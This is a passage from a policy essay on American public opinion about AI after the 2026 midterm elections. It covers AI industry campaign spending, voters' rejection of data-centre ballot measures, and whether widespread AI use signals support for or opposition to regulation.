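Democrats made large gains across the country in the 2026 midterms. Friedman's *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026) reported that they flipped at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would win at least 258 of the 435 House seats. One of those Senate seats was in Kansas, where White found only $81,000 of AI money, so Graham might well have lost South Carolina even without any help from AI groups. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026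 midterm elections* (2026) reported that most voters seemed exhausted and exasperated by Trump. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and three in ten named the state of democracy.

The elections weakened one reason for legislators to oppose AI rules. Molly White argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that the cryptocurrency industry's influence in Congress depends on members fearing its money. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future, which put most of its general-election money into safe seats and lost the competitive race on which it spent the most. Sam Altman, whose company's president is one of the network's main donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the network still had just over $20 million,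 which it can spend on the next primaries, where fewer people vote.

#### Data centres

Voters gave a much clearer answer on data centres, because they voted on the issue directly. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing*, 63% of voters opposed building one nearby, up from 42% in December 2025. In CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), more than half of voters called the issue a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area, but still mostly voted Republican.

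These votes are a setback for the opportunity-first case, since faster permits for data centres are a large part of the administration's AI Action Plan. They are weaker evidence of what the public thinks about testing models or preventing bias. A person may oppose a data centre because of the noise or the electricity bill and have no view on whether CAISI should test a chatbot. The measures also went to voters in places where opponents had organised, so 40 out of 41 probably overstates the opposition a national vote would show.

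### Does using AI count as a vote for it?

Supporters of the opportunity-first case can reply that people's behaviour reveals more than their answers to pollsters. Telling an interviewer that AI is moving too fast takes little effort, but using AI takes time and sometimes money, so people presumably use it because they get something in return. Economists call this a revealed preference. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that use had risen even as opinions of AI grew worse.

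Polls can exaggerate public hostility to AI. Many people who dislike AI in general evidently find it useful for specific purposes, and 61% of Americans believe it has a strong capacity to relieve suffering and open up new possibilities, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*. A politician who took the polls as a demand to get rid of chatbots would soon face objections from people who rely on them.

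Advocates answer that people who use a product may still want it regulated. Most people who drive every day, for example, want other drivers to have working brakes. Harbath's own figures support this reply, because 81% of the same voters said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. If 53% use AI weekly and 81% want a plan, at least 34% do both, which is nearly two-thirds of the weekly users. A "plan" could mean light rules rather than strict ones, but the overlap suggests that many regular users want some kind of regulation.

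People's use of a product also shows only how much it is worth to those who choose it. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay has not agreed to the risk that someone else will use it to attack a hospital. A tenant rejected by a landlord's software did not choose that software. Some workers use AI because their employers tell them to.

The argument from use is therefore stronger against the 30% who would stop the development of powerful systems than against the 86% who would require safety standards. A halt would leave people with the models they already have but deny them improvements that many would probably want. A requirement to test models and report the results would take very little away from users, so their enthusiasm for the models is little reason to think they would object.
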